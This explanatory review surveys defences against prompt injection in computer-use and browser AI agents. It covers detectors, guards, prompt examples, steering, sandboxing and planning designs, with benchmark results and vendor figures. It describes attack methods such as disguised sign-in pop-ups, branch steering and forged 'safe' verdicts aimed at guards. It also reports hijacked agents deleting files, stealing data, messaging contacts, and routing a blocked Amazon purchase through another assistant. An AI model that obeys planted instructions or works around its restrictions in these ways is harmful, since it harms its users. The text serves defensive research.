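A developer who can't keep hostile content off the screen can still try to catch an attack before it does harm. Separate software can inspect each screenshot or each action the agent proposes. The developer can also put warnings in the agent's prompt or change the model. Most of these defences did well in their designers' tests, but when another team tried several of them on ordinary-looking pop-ups in November 2026, most barely helped.

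### Detectors that look for instructions

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors on attacks from six earlier studies. Half of the detectors examine a piece of text from a webpage, such as a comment or an image caption, and half examine a picture or a whole screenshot.

The detectors worked fairly well on many attacks that contained explicit instructions or visibly changed the page. GPT-4o, prompted to say whether a screenshot contained an injection, caught 94% of the attacks from *VPI-Bench* and 75% of a separate set of pop-ups, but none of the 500 screenshots with pixel changes too slight for people to notice. The text detectors caught none of the planted form fields that lacked explicit instructions. When the researchers reworded a set of planted forum posts to remove the explicit instructions but keep the purpose, the share caught by the best text detector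 fell from 70% to 36%.

Training a detector on one attack didn't help much with others. A text classifier trained on the forum posts caught 90% of them but none of the other attacks.

Combining detectors helped a little. When an alarm from any one text detector was enough to flag an item, the detectors together caught 31% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. A page in this part of the dataset had 6.7 such items on average, so if the errors are independent, about 15.5% of harmless pages would set off at least one alarm.

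Requiring a majority of the detectors to agree removed the false alarms but cut the detection rate to 6%.

### SnapGuard: image statistics and extracted phrases

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for simpler signs of an attack without using a large model. Its software receives only the screenshot and makes two checks.

The first check relies on the fact that ordinary webpages are full of photos, text and borders, while an injected panel is often plain. At each pixel, the software calculates the gradient $g$, which measures how sharply the brightness changes there. It then calculates the variance of the gradient over the whole screenshot:

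$$\phi=\mathrm{mean}(g^2)-\mathrm{mean}(g)^2.$$

A score below 4,450 is suspicious. Suppose one pixel in five is on an edge with a gradient of 200, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. The score is then 8,000 − 1,600 = 6,400, which is normal. If a plain pop-up covers half of those edges, the score falls to 4,000 − 400 = 3,600, which is suspicious.

The second check extracts the text from the screenshot twice, once unchanged and once after inverting the nearly white areas, which can bring out faint writing. It then searches the text for requests to click something, follow a link or provide a password, and for attempts to override the agent's instructions. SnapGuard combines the results of the two checks to decide whether to block the page.

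On the *WAInjectBench* images, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. GPT-4o caught 55% with no false alarms, but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard. For attacks that change pixels only slightly, SnapGuard caught 53% and GPT-4o caught none.

SnapGuard did worse than its average on altered product photos, the kind of attack the dishonest kettle seller would use. It flagged 75% of these photos when it received them alone, but only 13% when they were part of a full screenshot. It also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, so it did no better than chance on full screenshots.

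### WARD: a guard trained on attacks

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains small vision-language models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, to act as guards. Each guard receives the user's request, a screenshot of the page and its HTML. It outputs a verdict on whether the page contains an attack, along with the attack's location, its likely goal and the reasons for the verdict.

WARD runs while the agent is choosing its next action, so it adds no delay. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same group that works the same way. If the earlier guard flags a problem, the software asks the user to approve the agent's action and ends the task if the user refuses.

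The first of WARD's three training stages used about 178,000 examples from real websites and imitations of email, messaging, shopping and similar services. About half were harmless, and many of these had a harmless message in the same kind of pop-up, banner or comment as the attacks, so the guard couldn't succeed by treating every pop-up as hostile.

The second stage dealt with messages aimed at the guard itself, such as a forged verdict that the page is safe. When such messages appeared in both the HTML and the screenshot, the larger model's detection rate on *VPI-Bench* stayed at 100% with this stage but fell to 17% without it.

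In the third stage, another model rewrote attacks up to five times each, using the guard's reasoning to find weaknesses. A validator discarded any rewritten attack that it didn't classify as a valid malicious injection, so pop-ups with innocent wording may rarely have reached the guard. The guard then trained on the attacks it had missed.

WARD caught every attack in four collections that it had not trained on, including *VPI-Bench*. During ordinary web tasks, it raised false alarms on about 0.25% of 7,605 steps, compared with 7% to 13% for the two versions of WebAgentGuard. When Cao and colleagues ran their attack generator again with up to ten attempts per case, it got past WARD in 3% to 6% of cases. That test favours WARD, because the same generator had helped to train it. Text attacks from a different team's generator succeeded about 3% of the time, but they didn't involve webpages. None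 of these tests used altered pixels that an attacker with the model's weights can compute.

### DeAction: checking the action

The guards in *WARD* and *SnapGuard* check the page. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, which checks what the agent is about to do. An action passes if it serves the user's request and not someone else's instruction, does no unauthorised harm, and could reasonably help with the task, even if it isn't the best way to do it.

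Suppose an agent shopping for a kettle meets a hostile pop-up and proposes to open a file of bank details. DeAction first prompts a language model to judge quickly whether this is an obvious step in buying a kettle. Since it isn't, the model then searches the screenshot for planted instructions, works out what the proposed click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. DeAction blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent proposes another action. This can happen up to three times.

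DeAction also needs a record of what the agent has done so far. After each step, a model summarises the change on the screen in about 41 tokens, whereas a screenshot would take more than 1,000. In the researchers' comparison, these summaries gave better results than screenshots of the earlier steps.

The DeAction tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant as the guard. The first two columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the last two show how often the agent completed ordinary desktop tasks.

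| Agent | Attacks, no guard | Attacks, DeAction | Tasks, no guard | Tasks, DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% | 4% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 39.0% | 39.6% |

The attack rates are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 attacks per agent, so 2% may be a single success. The drop is still too large to be chance. The guard took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step. It objected to 16% of steps, and the agent corrected 78% of those.

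DeAction did less well on a separate set of 2,264 human-labelled actions. With GPT-5.1 Instant, it caught 86% of the bad actions, but 27% of its alarms were false. Nearly half of the actions in this set were bad, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use, where most actions are fine.

Ning and colleagues report that well-disguised instructions can get past the guard, and that it sometimes misidentifies what is at the coordinates of a click. The kettle seller's attack would probably get past it too, because clicking on a kettle is a reasonable step when the user has asked for one. DeAction would have to compare the products itself to detect that the agent had picked the wrong one.

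### Warnings and worked examples

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the prompt, but Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) found that telling agents to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) instead gives the agent worked examples, each with a screenshot and a sample reply. If the screenshot shows a pop-up, the reply first lists the suspicious parts of the screen and then plans an action that avoids them. Other examples pair a harmless page with a reply saying that nothing is unusual, so that the agent doesn't treat every screen as suspicious.

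With GPT-4o, the examples reduced the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%, while a plain warning reduced it only to 53.8%. The results were similar with Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, also models from 2024. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks with the examples than without them.

In one comparison, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time when the agent's reply covered risks before the plan, and 5.7% when the plan came first. In one failure, the agent decided to click the pop-up, then noted that it was unusual but argued that clicking it fitted the task. The decision it had already written seems to have biased the safety check.

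Examples also helped against pop-ups in a different style from those in the examples, though these attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the examples closely matched the attack. Yang and colleagues didn't let the attacker adapt to the examples.

### Training and steering the model

Guards and warnings leave the model itself unchanged, so it still tends to follow planted instructions. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to change this tendency while the model is running, without retraining it.

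They recorded the internal activity of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, as it processed answers that followed the user's instruction and answers that followed one planted in an image. In most layers, a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. If $a$ is the list of numbers that describes the activity in a layer, the classifier's score is $w\cdot a+b$, which is positive when the model is following the attacker. ARGUS pushes the activity towards the user's side:

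$$a'=a-\alpha w,\qquad \alpha=\max\left(0,\ \frac{w\cdot a+b+\tau}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right).$$

The safety margin $\tau$ sets how far below zero the score must be. With a margin of 2, a score of 3 becomes −2, and a score of −4 does not change. For the first word of the reply, ARGUS instead uses a fixed push to start the model in the right direction.

Many directions separate the two behaviours, and steering the model along some of them makes it worse at its task. ARGUS searches for a combination of directions that keeps the user's answer correct. It also uses one classifier to decide whether an image contains an injection and another to check the result. If the model still seems to be following the attacker, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal. These steps add about three milliseconds per image.

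The table shows how often the model carried out the planted instruction and how often it answered the user correctly.

| Defence | Carried out planted instruction | Correct answer, hostile image | Correct answer, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% |
| General warning | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Instruction to ignore text in images | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% |
| Training on attacks | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
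| Removing the text with an image editor | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% |

Telling the model to ignore planted text made things worse, perhaps by drawing its attention to that text. Removing the text worked best on hostile images but took almost 13 seconds per image.

The test was fairly easy. The planted text was black on a white block beside the picture, and the attacker only wanted the model to print random strings. The model answered questions and did not operate a computer. Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about ARGUS. ARGUS needs access to the model's internal activity, so people who use a closed model through a developer's service can't add it themselves.

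Training against injections has improved since then. *SecPO* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B that was trained only on injections in text but also learned to resist injections in images. The paper tests it with *Repeat-After-Me*, the automated search that Chen and colleagues had used to find wording that works on leading models. With up to 1,600 attempts per case, the search never got the model to reveal private facts or make the attacker's tool call, and it also failed against an OpenClaw agent. Attacks succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against the undefended model and one trained with an older method, Meta-SecAlign. Accuracy on harmless documents fell from 96.0% to 95.2% after the training.

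This is the strongest result of any defence in this section against an attacker who keeps trying. But it covers only one model, and a search of this kind has little to guide it if every attempt fails completely. The planted requests were also unrelated to the user's question, so a model that has learned to ignore them may still click on a notice that seems to be a normal part of the website.

### Pop-ups that hide their destination

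AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses pop-ups that ask visitors to prove they are human, sign in again or allow notifications, as many real websites do. Clicking the button starts a download or opens a fake sign-in or permission page. The button's destination is in the page's code but doesn't appear in the screenshot.

The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three destinations to make 180 pages. They made one set for browser-use agents and another for computer-use agents, for 360 pages in all. On each page, the agent had an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television.

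The evaluation used three levels of attack success. Diversion means the agent reached the attacker's page, and engagement means it clicked or typed there. Compromise means it requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission. Downloads have no attacker's page, so only the third level applies to them. A detector's alarm ended the run, so an attack counted as a compromise only if it finished before any alarm.

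The researchers first used fixed pages, then let the attacker adapt. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but didn't have its weights. For up to ten rounds, a language model revised the pop-up's wording and appearance within set limits, using feedback from the defended agent. The table shows the compromise rates.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
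|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Warning about pop-ups | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81% | 92% | 78% | 92% |

The averages cover 11 defences for browser-use agents and 10 for computer-use agents. Most of the 92% has little to do with adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. WARD is the clearest case. With the same agent, it reduced compromise to zero on the openly worded pop-ups from *VPI-Bench* but made almost no difference on the new pages. It had been trained to recognise text that sounds like an attack, and a request to sign in again doesn't sound like one.

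The few defences that had worked were weaker against attackers who adapted. SnapGuard had done best on the fixed pages, but nearly all of its alarms came from its check on image gradients. The browser-use screenshots also had plain borders, which lowered their scores and probably helped SnapGuard. Attackers control how a pop-up looks, and a few rounds of revision were enough to undo most of the protection.

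In the fixed attacks, the computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but it never clicked or typed there because SnapGuard raised an alarm as soon as the page loaded. That was too late for downloads, which need only one click. All of the compromises were downloads, so the overall compromise rate of 24.3% means that about 73% of the download attacks succeeded.

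DeAction and the worked examples worked better against some attack goals than others. On permission pages, DeAction limited the adaptive attack's success rate against the browser-use agent to 43.3%, because granting a permission has little to do with the agent's task of finding a cheap television. On sign-in pages, the worked examples limited the attack's success rate against the computer-use agent to 46.7%, because one example shows an agent refusing to enter a password.

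### How far the results apply to leading products

All the main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the agent. Without a defence, it was compromised about nine times in ten, and a leading model might do much better. Pop-ups rarely worked on the leading models that Saban tested, but those pop-ups stated the attacker's task openly, so the results don't show how such models would respond to a routine sign-in notice.

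Zhang and colleagues also ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas its designers had used GPT-5.1 Instant and found that DeAction's longer analysis gets much worse with a weaker model. These results are therefore weak evidence of how DeAction performs with a strong model. Zhang and colleagues also ended each run at the first blocked action, so the agent never received DeAction's explanation or got to try again.

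The results for WARD and SnapGuard should carry over better. Both ran largely as published, and a detector that raises no alarm on a page does not protect any agent that visits it. However, a stronger agent could still close the pop-up by itself.

The pages that fooled the first agent in at least two of three runs also worked on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average compromise rates between 84% and 95%. Selecting only these pages raises the rates, but an attacker could evidently prepare a page on one small model and use it on another.

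The benchmark may overstate the harm because it counts typing anything into the sign-in form as a compromise, even if it isn't the user's password. It may also understate the harm because it allows only ten rounds of revision, far fewer than *Repeat-After-Me* does.

### The cost of false alarms

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. Compromise fell to 0% for both kinds of agent, though this was measured on the fixed attack pages, not on new ones adapted to the retrained guard. The retrained guard also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, compared with 1.1% before. Its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups in the style of *VPI-Bench* rose from zero to more than 40%.

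Suppose one pop-up in a thousand is malicious. Even at the lower of the two rates, the retrained guard would raise about 390 alarms per thousand pop-ups, and only one would be real. If the software asked the user to decide each time, as WebAgentGuard does, most people would soon approve everything without looking.

DeAction had a similar problem with the 8-billion-parameter guard. On clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 browser-use runs and 5 of 60 computer-use runs. None of the detectors raised an alarm on these pages, not even SnapGuard, which had a 14% false-alarm rate on screenshots in its designers' own test. The 60 runs covered only 20 pages from ten websites, so they are a weaker test than the designers' own.

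Retraining WARD with more harmless pop-ups might reduce the false alarms, since its original training included attacks paired with harmless messages. But no detector can use a screenshot to tell a genuine sign-in notice from a fake that looks exactly the same, so catching 90% of such fakes means also flagging 90% of the genuine notices.

To do better, the guard needs the button's destination, which some guards discard. WebAgentGuard shortens its input by removing HTML attributes, including link addresses, because the agent can't see them on the page.

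## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

No guard, warning or training method stops every attack, so a careful developer assumes that some will succeed and limits the damage in advance. A hijacked agent can misuse only the accounts, files and network connections it can reach, but agents need many of these to do useful work.

### From a forum post to the user's files

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, tested how text on a website can lead an agent to damage its user's computer. The study, published at ICLR in 2026, connected a virtual Ubuntu desktop to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. In each test, the user wants the agent to find instructions online and carry them out on the desktop, for instance to install a program. The attacker can add text only where the site lets people write, and uses it to tell the agent that some harmful step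 has to come first.

The researchers combined nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals. They tested each pair in four versions, with the user's request either vague or specific and the attacker's instruction either code or plain language, for a total of 864 cases. Some goals are to damage or disable the computer, for example by deleting a security folder or filling the disk. Others are to steal a file, which takes the agent from the web to the desktop and back.

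In the main test, software put each agent directly on the page with the planted text. The agents worked from screenshots. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Agent | Attempted the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
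| Operator (OpenAI), every request approved | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with a watchful user | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Theft was usually harder for these agents than damage. Through the chat service, their theft completion rates ranged from 3% (Operator with a watchful user) to 30% (GPT-4o). None of them completed a theft through the forum or the file-sharing service, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in at least half of the cases on every site.

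Newer agents are more capable, which also makes them better at completing attacks. Liao and colleagues tested agents on 50 of the most successful attacks, making them start the task from the beginning and find the page themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25 of the 50 and often got lost on the way. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 38 of 46. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 25 of 50 and recognised the attack in the other 25.

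These rates are high partly because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked well. The user had also sent the agent to the web for instructions, so following the planted ones fit the task. This may be why Opus 4.6 did so much worse here than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did against Saban's pop-ups.

### What each restriction stops

A developer or user can cut this path from web to desktop in several places, but each restriction also rules out some legitimate work.

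| Restriction | Harm it can stop | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, such as no terminal | Deleting system files, changing settings | Installing or repairing software |
| A separate account, or none | Reading the user's email, posting in their name | Answering email, ordering with saved details |
| An isolated machine | Theft of or damage to the user's own files | Editing those files, unless the user copies them in |
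| A list of permitted sites | Visits to the attacker's site, uploads to it | Open-ended research, trying an unfamiliar shop |
| A check on where links lead | Hidden downloads, fake sign-in pages | Following honest links to unknown sites |
| User confirmation | Payments and messages the user didn't want | Running unattended |

Zenity's Stav Cohen, quoted by Notebookcheck, advises people to assume that an attacker will hijack their browser agent and to remove everything it doesn't need, including access to their main mailbox, cloud storage and code repositories. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI offered a logged-out mode for the same purpose and recommended specific instructions over vague ones such as "take whatever action is needed". In *RedTeamCUA*'s tests, attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was specific, which supports OpenAI's advice on instructions.

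The restrictions work best in combination. Running the agent on an isolated machine protects the files on the user's own computer, but if the agent is signed in to the user's email on that machine, it can still leak the email. A list of permitted sites wouldn't necessarily have stopped the thefts in *RedTeamCUA* either, because the attacker wanted the file sent through the same chat, forum or file-sharing service that the user's task required.

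Link checks would help against the disguised pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI. In a browser, software can look up which element is under the agent's click and compare its destination with the sites the task needs. This is harder in ordinary desktop programs, where a button may have no readable destination. An attacker can also link to a harmless site that leads to a hostile one, so the software has to check every site along the way.

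Operator asks the user to approve important actions and alerts them when it detects a possible injection. Together, these features lowered the attack success rate from 30.9% to 7.6%. The researchers assumed that the user stopped the attack whenever one of these messages appeared during it. In the 50 longer tests, the injection alert stopped 30 attacks, while ordinary requests for permission stopped only 3. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the user that something was wrong, and a user who routinely clicks "approve" would benefit much less.

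The dishonest kettle seller would get past most of these restrictions, because the user authorised buying a kettle from this shop. A spending limit would cap the loss. Asking the user to confirm the purchase would help only if they looked at the product and compared it with the alternatives, which is much of the work they wanted to avoid.

### Planning before reading

With all of these restrictions, a model that has read the attacker's text still decides what to do next. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 for agents that use text-based tools, a planning model instead sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A second model then reads the untrusted content and returns values to the program, such as a name or a date, but it can't change the program.

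Suppose the user asks the agent to email some meeting notes to Anna. The program looks up Anna's address, finds the notes and sends them. A sentence planted in the notes can't make the agent forward a password, because the program has no such step. The attacker might still supply a false address for Anna, so CaMeL adds rules about which data may go where.

Clicks make this approach much harder. A command to send an email has a clear meaning, so software can apply a rule to it. A click at a pair of coordinates might sign the user in or delete their files, depending on what is on the screen. Showing the planner the screen would expose it to the attacker, so it has to plan without information about whether the browser is open, whether a cookie notice covers the page or where the search box is.

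In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make the planner prepare for all of these situations in advance. For the kettle, the program might first query the second model to check whether a cookie notice is visible. If so, it requests the position of the button that closes the notice, clicks there, and checks that the notice has gone before looking for the search box. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on text-based tools. About half of each program consists of alternatives that never run.

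The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks that Zhang, Yu and Yang also used. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks. With the defence, it solved 28% of those 109 tasks when it had a single plan and 57% when it could try five. The 57% is an upper limit for practical use, because someone would have to recognise which of the five plans had worked.

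The attacker can still influence what happens within a fixed plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advert looks like a cookie notice. When the program queries the second model for the position of the cookie notice, the model returns the position of the advert. The program runs exactly as written, but its click opens the attacker's site.

Researchers tried two defences against this. The first compares the model's answer with the page's code. It caught the fake notice in a static Google advert because the code labelled the frame as an advertisement, but missed it in another type of advert where the attacker could replace the label. The second asks a different model to confirm the answer, but a pixel pattern in the advert got past it even when the researchers accepted many false alarms.

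Branch steering is easiest when the attacker can guess part of the plan. Almost every browsing task has to deal with cookie notices, so a fake one will often match a step in the plan. To misdirect a bank transfer, the attacker would probably have to deceive the second model several times in a row. The kettle seller has to deceive it only once, because any shopping plan must have the second model choose which kettle to click.

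### Planning one action at a time

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found another way to exploit the step that locates a button. They gave Foerster and colleagues' system the task of upvoting a forum post. In 4 of 5 runs, planted content made the second model return the position of a different post's downvote button, and the program again ran as written.

Their own design, Secure-CUA, plans a single action at a time. Before each action, software covers the untrusted parts of the screen, such as reviews and adverts, with labelled blocks. The planner sees the covered screen and writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes which questions the agent will ask about the covered parts, what type of answer it will accept and how it may use each answer. Only then does an isolated model look under the blocks. If $I_t^{\text{tr}}$ and $I_t^{\text{un}}$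 are the trusted and untrusted parts of the screen, the action is

$$a_t=f_t\big(I_t^{\text{tr}},\ g_t(I_t^{\text{un}})\big),$$

where $g_t$ extracts the answers and $f_t$ uses them. The planner commits to both functions before anything reads $I_t^{\text{un}}$.

Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The program fixes the action (typing) and the target (the description field), and the review supplies only the text. If the review contains an instruction to change the title instead, the agent types that instruction into the description with the rest of the review. The model that locates the field receives only the covered screen, so a misleading advert can't redirect the click.

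The planner sees a fresh, covered screen before each action, so it doesn't have to predict the whole task. Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 web tasks five times with each of three models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 55.12% |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% |
| Whole plan fixed in advance (Foerster and colleagues) | 13.17% |

The average loss was small, but results varied widely. Gemini's task completion rate was 20.4 percentage points higher with Secure-CUA on the shop administration site, while the largest loss with Opus 5 was 13.4 points. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the ordinary agent and used 10% more tokens.

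None of these runs included an attack. The argument for Secure-CUA's security relies on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the software labels everything an attacker controls as untrusted. The researchers wrote the labelling rules for the four test sites by hand. On a new site, if the rules missed an advert containing an attacker's content, the planner would see that content directly.

Even with perfect labels, the seller's photo could affect the sale. The program can prevent the photo from sending the agent to another site or making it open a file, but if the program asks the isolated model which kettle looks best, a hostile photo can change the answer.

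### What developers report about current products

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives separate injection rates for computer use and browser use. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker tuned on the 14 scenarios made 200 attempts at each. The browser test has 110 scenarios with 10 attempts each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models reasoned before acting.

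| Model | Computer use, no added safeguards | Computer use, safeguards | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% (6) | 1.93% (5) | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.28% (2) | 0% (0) |

The safeguards check tool results for injections, and in the browser test they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The browser attacks reached the models through screenshots or page text. Anthropic doesn't report the two separately, so the table can't show whether images are more dangerous than text.

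The browser rates come from an easier test than the computer-use rates. Anthropic's testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% in similar scenarios.

Most of Fable 5.1's failures in the browser occurred when Claude Opus 4.8 was answering in its place, which happens when a filter flags a request as risky cybersecurity work. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. A filter meant to stop users from misusing the model had made some injections easier. Fable 5.2, released in November, still hands blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It blocks about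 60% fewer of them, so the problem should arise less often.

The rates also depend on the attacker. On 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without added safeguards. A version that Gray Swan had trained for longer succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same scenarios. A low rate in the computer-use test could also rise if someone builds a better attacker.

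Anthropic reports results for other companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tool use and computer use. The probability that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. For computer use alone, Fable 5.1's figure was 4.1%. The benchmark reuses attacks from public competitions, so it doesn't measure how well these models resist an attacker who adapts to them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

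### Zenity's attacks on AI browsers

In August 2026, Zenity presented complete attacks on real products. In one, according to SecurityWeek, a comment on the social network X sent OpenAI's Atlas browser to a hostile page. The agent then opened WhatsApp, read the user's contact list and sent phishing messages to everyone on it. It could not have read the contacts or sent the messages if it had been signed out of the user's accounts.

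In another attack, Atlas put goods in an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented the agent from clicking the final purchase button, so the agent asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order. The restriction needed to cover any way of making the purchase. A payment limit or a confirmation from the user's bank would apply however the order was placed.

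Zenity reported these attacks to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report. SecurityWeek says there is no easy patch, because the attacks use the browser's main function of reading web content and acting on sites where the user is signed in. OpenAI was due to shut Atlas down on 9 August, according to Notebookcheck.

Zenity also attacked Anthropic's Chrome extension. SecurityWeek reports that the user only had to ask Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contained invisible text. Zenity also defeated the mode in which Claude asks for permission before acting, according to Notebookcheck. CTech reports that on Comet, Gemini and Edge, attackers could reach developer tools and internal services on the user's machine, which could let them take control of the machine. Running the browser on an isolated machine would limit that damage. Some of the companies issued fixes,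 while others said the behaviour was intended.

The attacks on Atlas and Claude used text, so they are not evidence about altered pixels. They are also demonstrations without success rates. One successful demonstration is compatible with Anthropic's later result of no successes in 110 scenarios, because Zenity could choose the site, wording and timing, and needed to succeed only once.

### How to read a low rate

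An agent that resists 99% of attacks may still be likely to fail eventually. If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ exposures is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $n=200$, this is $1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$. An exposure means that the agent encounters a hostile item, so if one page in a thousand is hostile, the agent would have to load about 200,000 pages to reach 200 exposures.

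Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for different numbers of attempts against one model, and readers can compare these results with the formula.

| Attempts | Reported success against Opus 4.5 | Formula with $p=4.7\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

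The formula's estimate is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, because scenarios vary in difficulty. Attacks succeed early in the easy ones, and further attempts add less and less because almost nothing works in the rest. The results VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 on graphical interfaces follow the same pattern. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, where the formula would predict almost 100%. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. In Anthropic's September test, all five successful attacks against Opus 5 in computer use came from one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, they would typically have occurred in about four.

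The formula can also give too low a result. It assumes that $p$ stays the same, but an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one.

The chance that repeated exposure leads to a hijack depends most on whether the agent meets different attacks or the same one each time. Suppose that one hostile email in a hundred always fools a certain model and the other 99 never do. An agent that reads 200 different hostile emails, picked at random, has an 87% chance of being hijacked at least once, while an agent that reads one randomly picked email 200 times has a 1% chance.

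Now suppose a company has 200 employees whose agents all use this model, and an attacker sends the same email to everyone. On average two agents fall for it, just as they would if the failures were independent. But in any single attack, either no agents fall for it or, one time in a hundred, all 200 do.
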